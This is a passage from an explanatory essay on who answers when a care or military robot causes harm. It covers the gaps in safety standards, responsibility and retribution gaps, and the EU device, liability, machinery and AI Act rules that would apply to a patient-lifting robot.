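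A committee could hardly write such a test the way it writes a force limit. Other documents can cover some of what ISO 13482 leaves out. Under BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, designers should consider ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. Hospital procedures can cover more, for example by requiring a nurse to ask the patient and cover her before the robot moves. The gaps in ISO 13482 therefore show that a care robot needs to be more than safe, but not that the robot itself must do the moral reasoning.

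### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the robot carries on after the cry and injures the patient's shoulder. If its microphone was faulty, the maker is the obvious one to hold responsible. If the hospital switched off the alarm or left nobody on duty, the hospital should be held responsible. If a nurse heard the cry and ignored it, she is at least partly responsible, unless she had six other robots to watch and no realistic chance of responding.

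Responsibility is harder to assign when everything worked as intended and a learned controller still did something nobody expected. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Formosa and Ryan think law and convention can bridge it, much as a dog's owner can be answerable for a bite without having full control of the dog. Compulsory insurance could compensate the patient, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to see a person punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls this remaining problem a "retribution gap".

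A robot that reasons morally could make it easier to blame the wrong party. Reiter and colleagues report evidence that people who think an AI system harmed someone intentionally often blame the system as well as its developers and the company. The Andersons want the blame to stay with the designers and builders, and consider it an advantage that their robots aren't full ethical agents.

European law mostly takes the same view and puts duties on companies and the organisations that use their products. Several sets of rules could apply to a lifting robot:

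| EU rules | Date | What they mean for a lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Has applied since 26 May 2021 | If the robot is a medical device, its maker must show that it is safe and performs as claimed |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The maker can owe compensation for a defect, including one in software, even if it wasn't careless |
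| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Replaces the older machinery rules and covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Could require risk management, records and human oversight |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI will apply from two dates, both later than lawmakers first planned. The earlier date is for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A lifting robot would most likely fall into the later group, if it counts as high-risk at all. That depends partly on whether an outside body has to assess the product before sale, and ordinary patient hoists usually don't need such an assessment.

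Under the liability directive, the patient still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A patient whom the robot lifted against her will, without injuring her, would probably get no compensation under the directive, though she might have a claim against the hospital under national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so claims based on carelessness still vary between countries.

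The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In military use, responsibility falls mainly on the state and on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can be prosecuted. International law can also hold commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but this rule fits robots poorly because a robot can't commit a crime. Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle how closely a commander should have supervised an autonomous weapon.

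A bomb disposal robot's actions are usually easier to trace to a person, since an operator chooses each movement. But human control doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. People made every important decision in the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished none of them.
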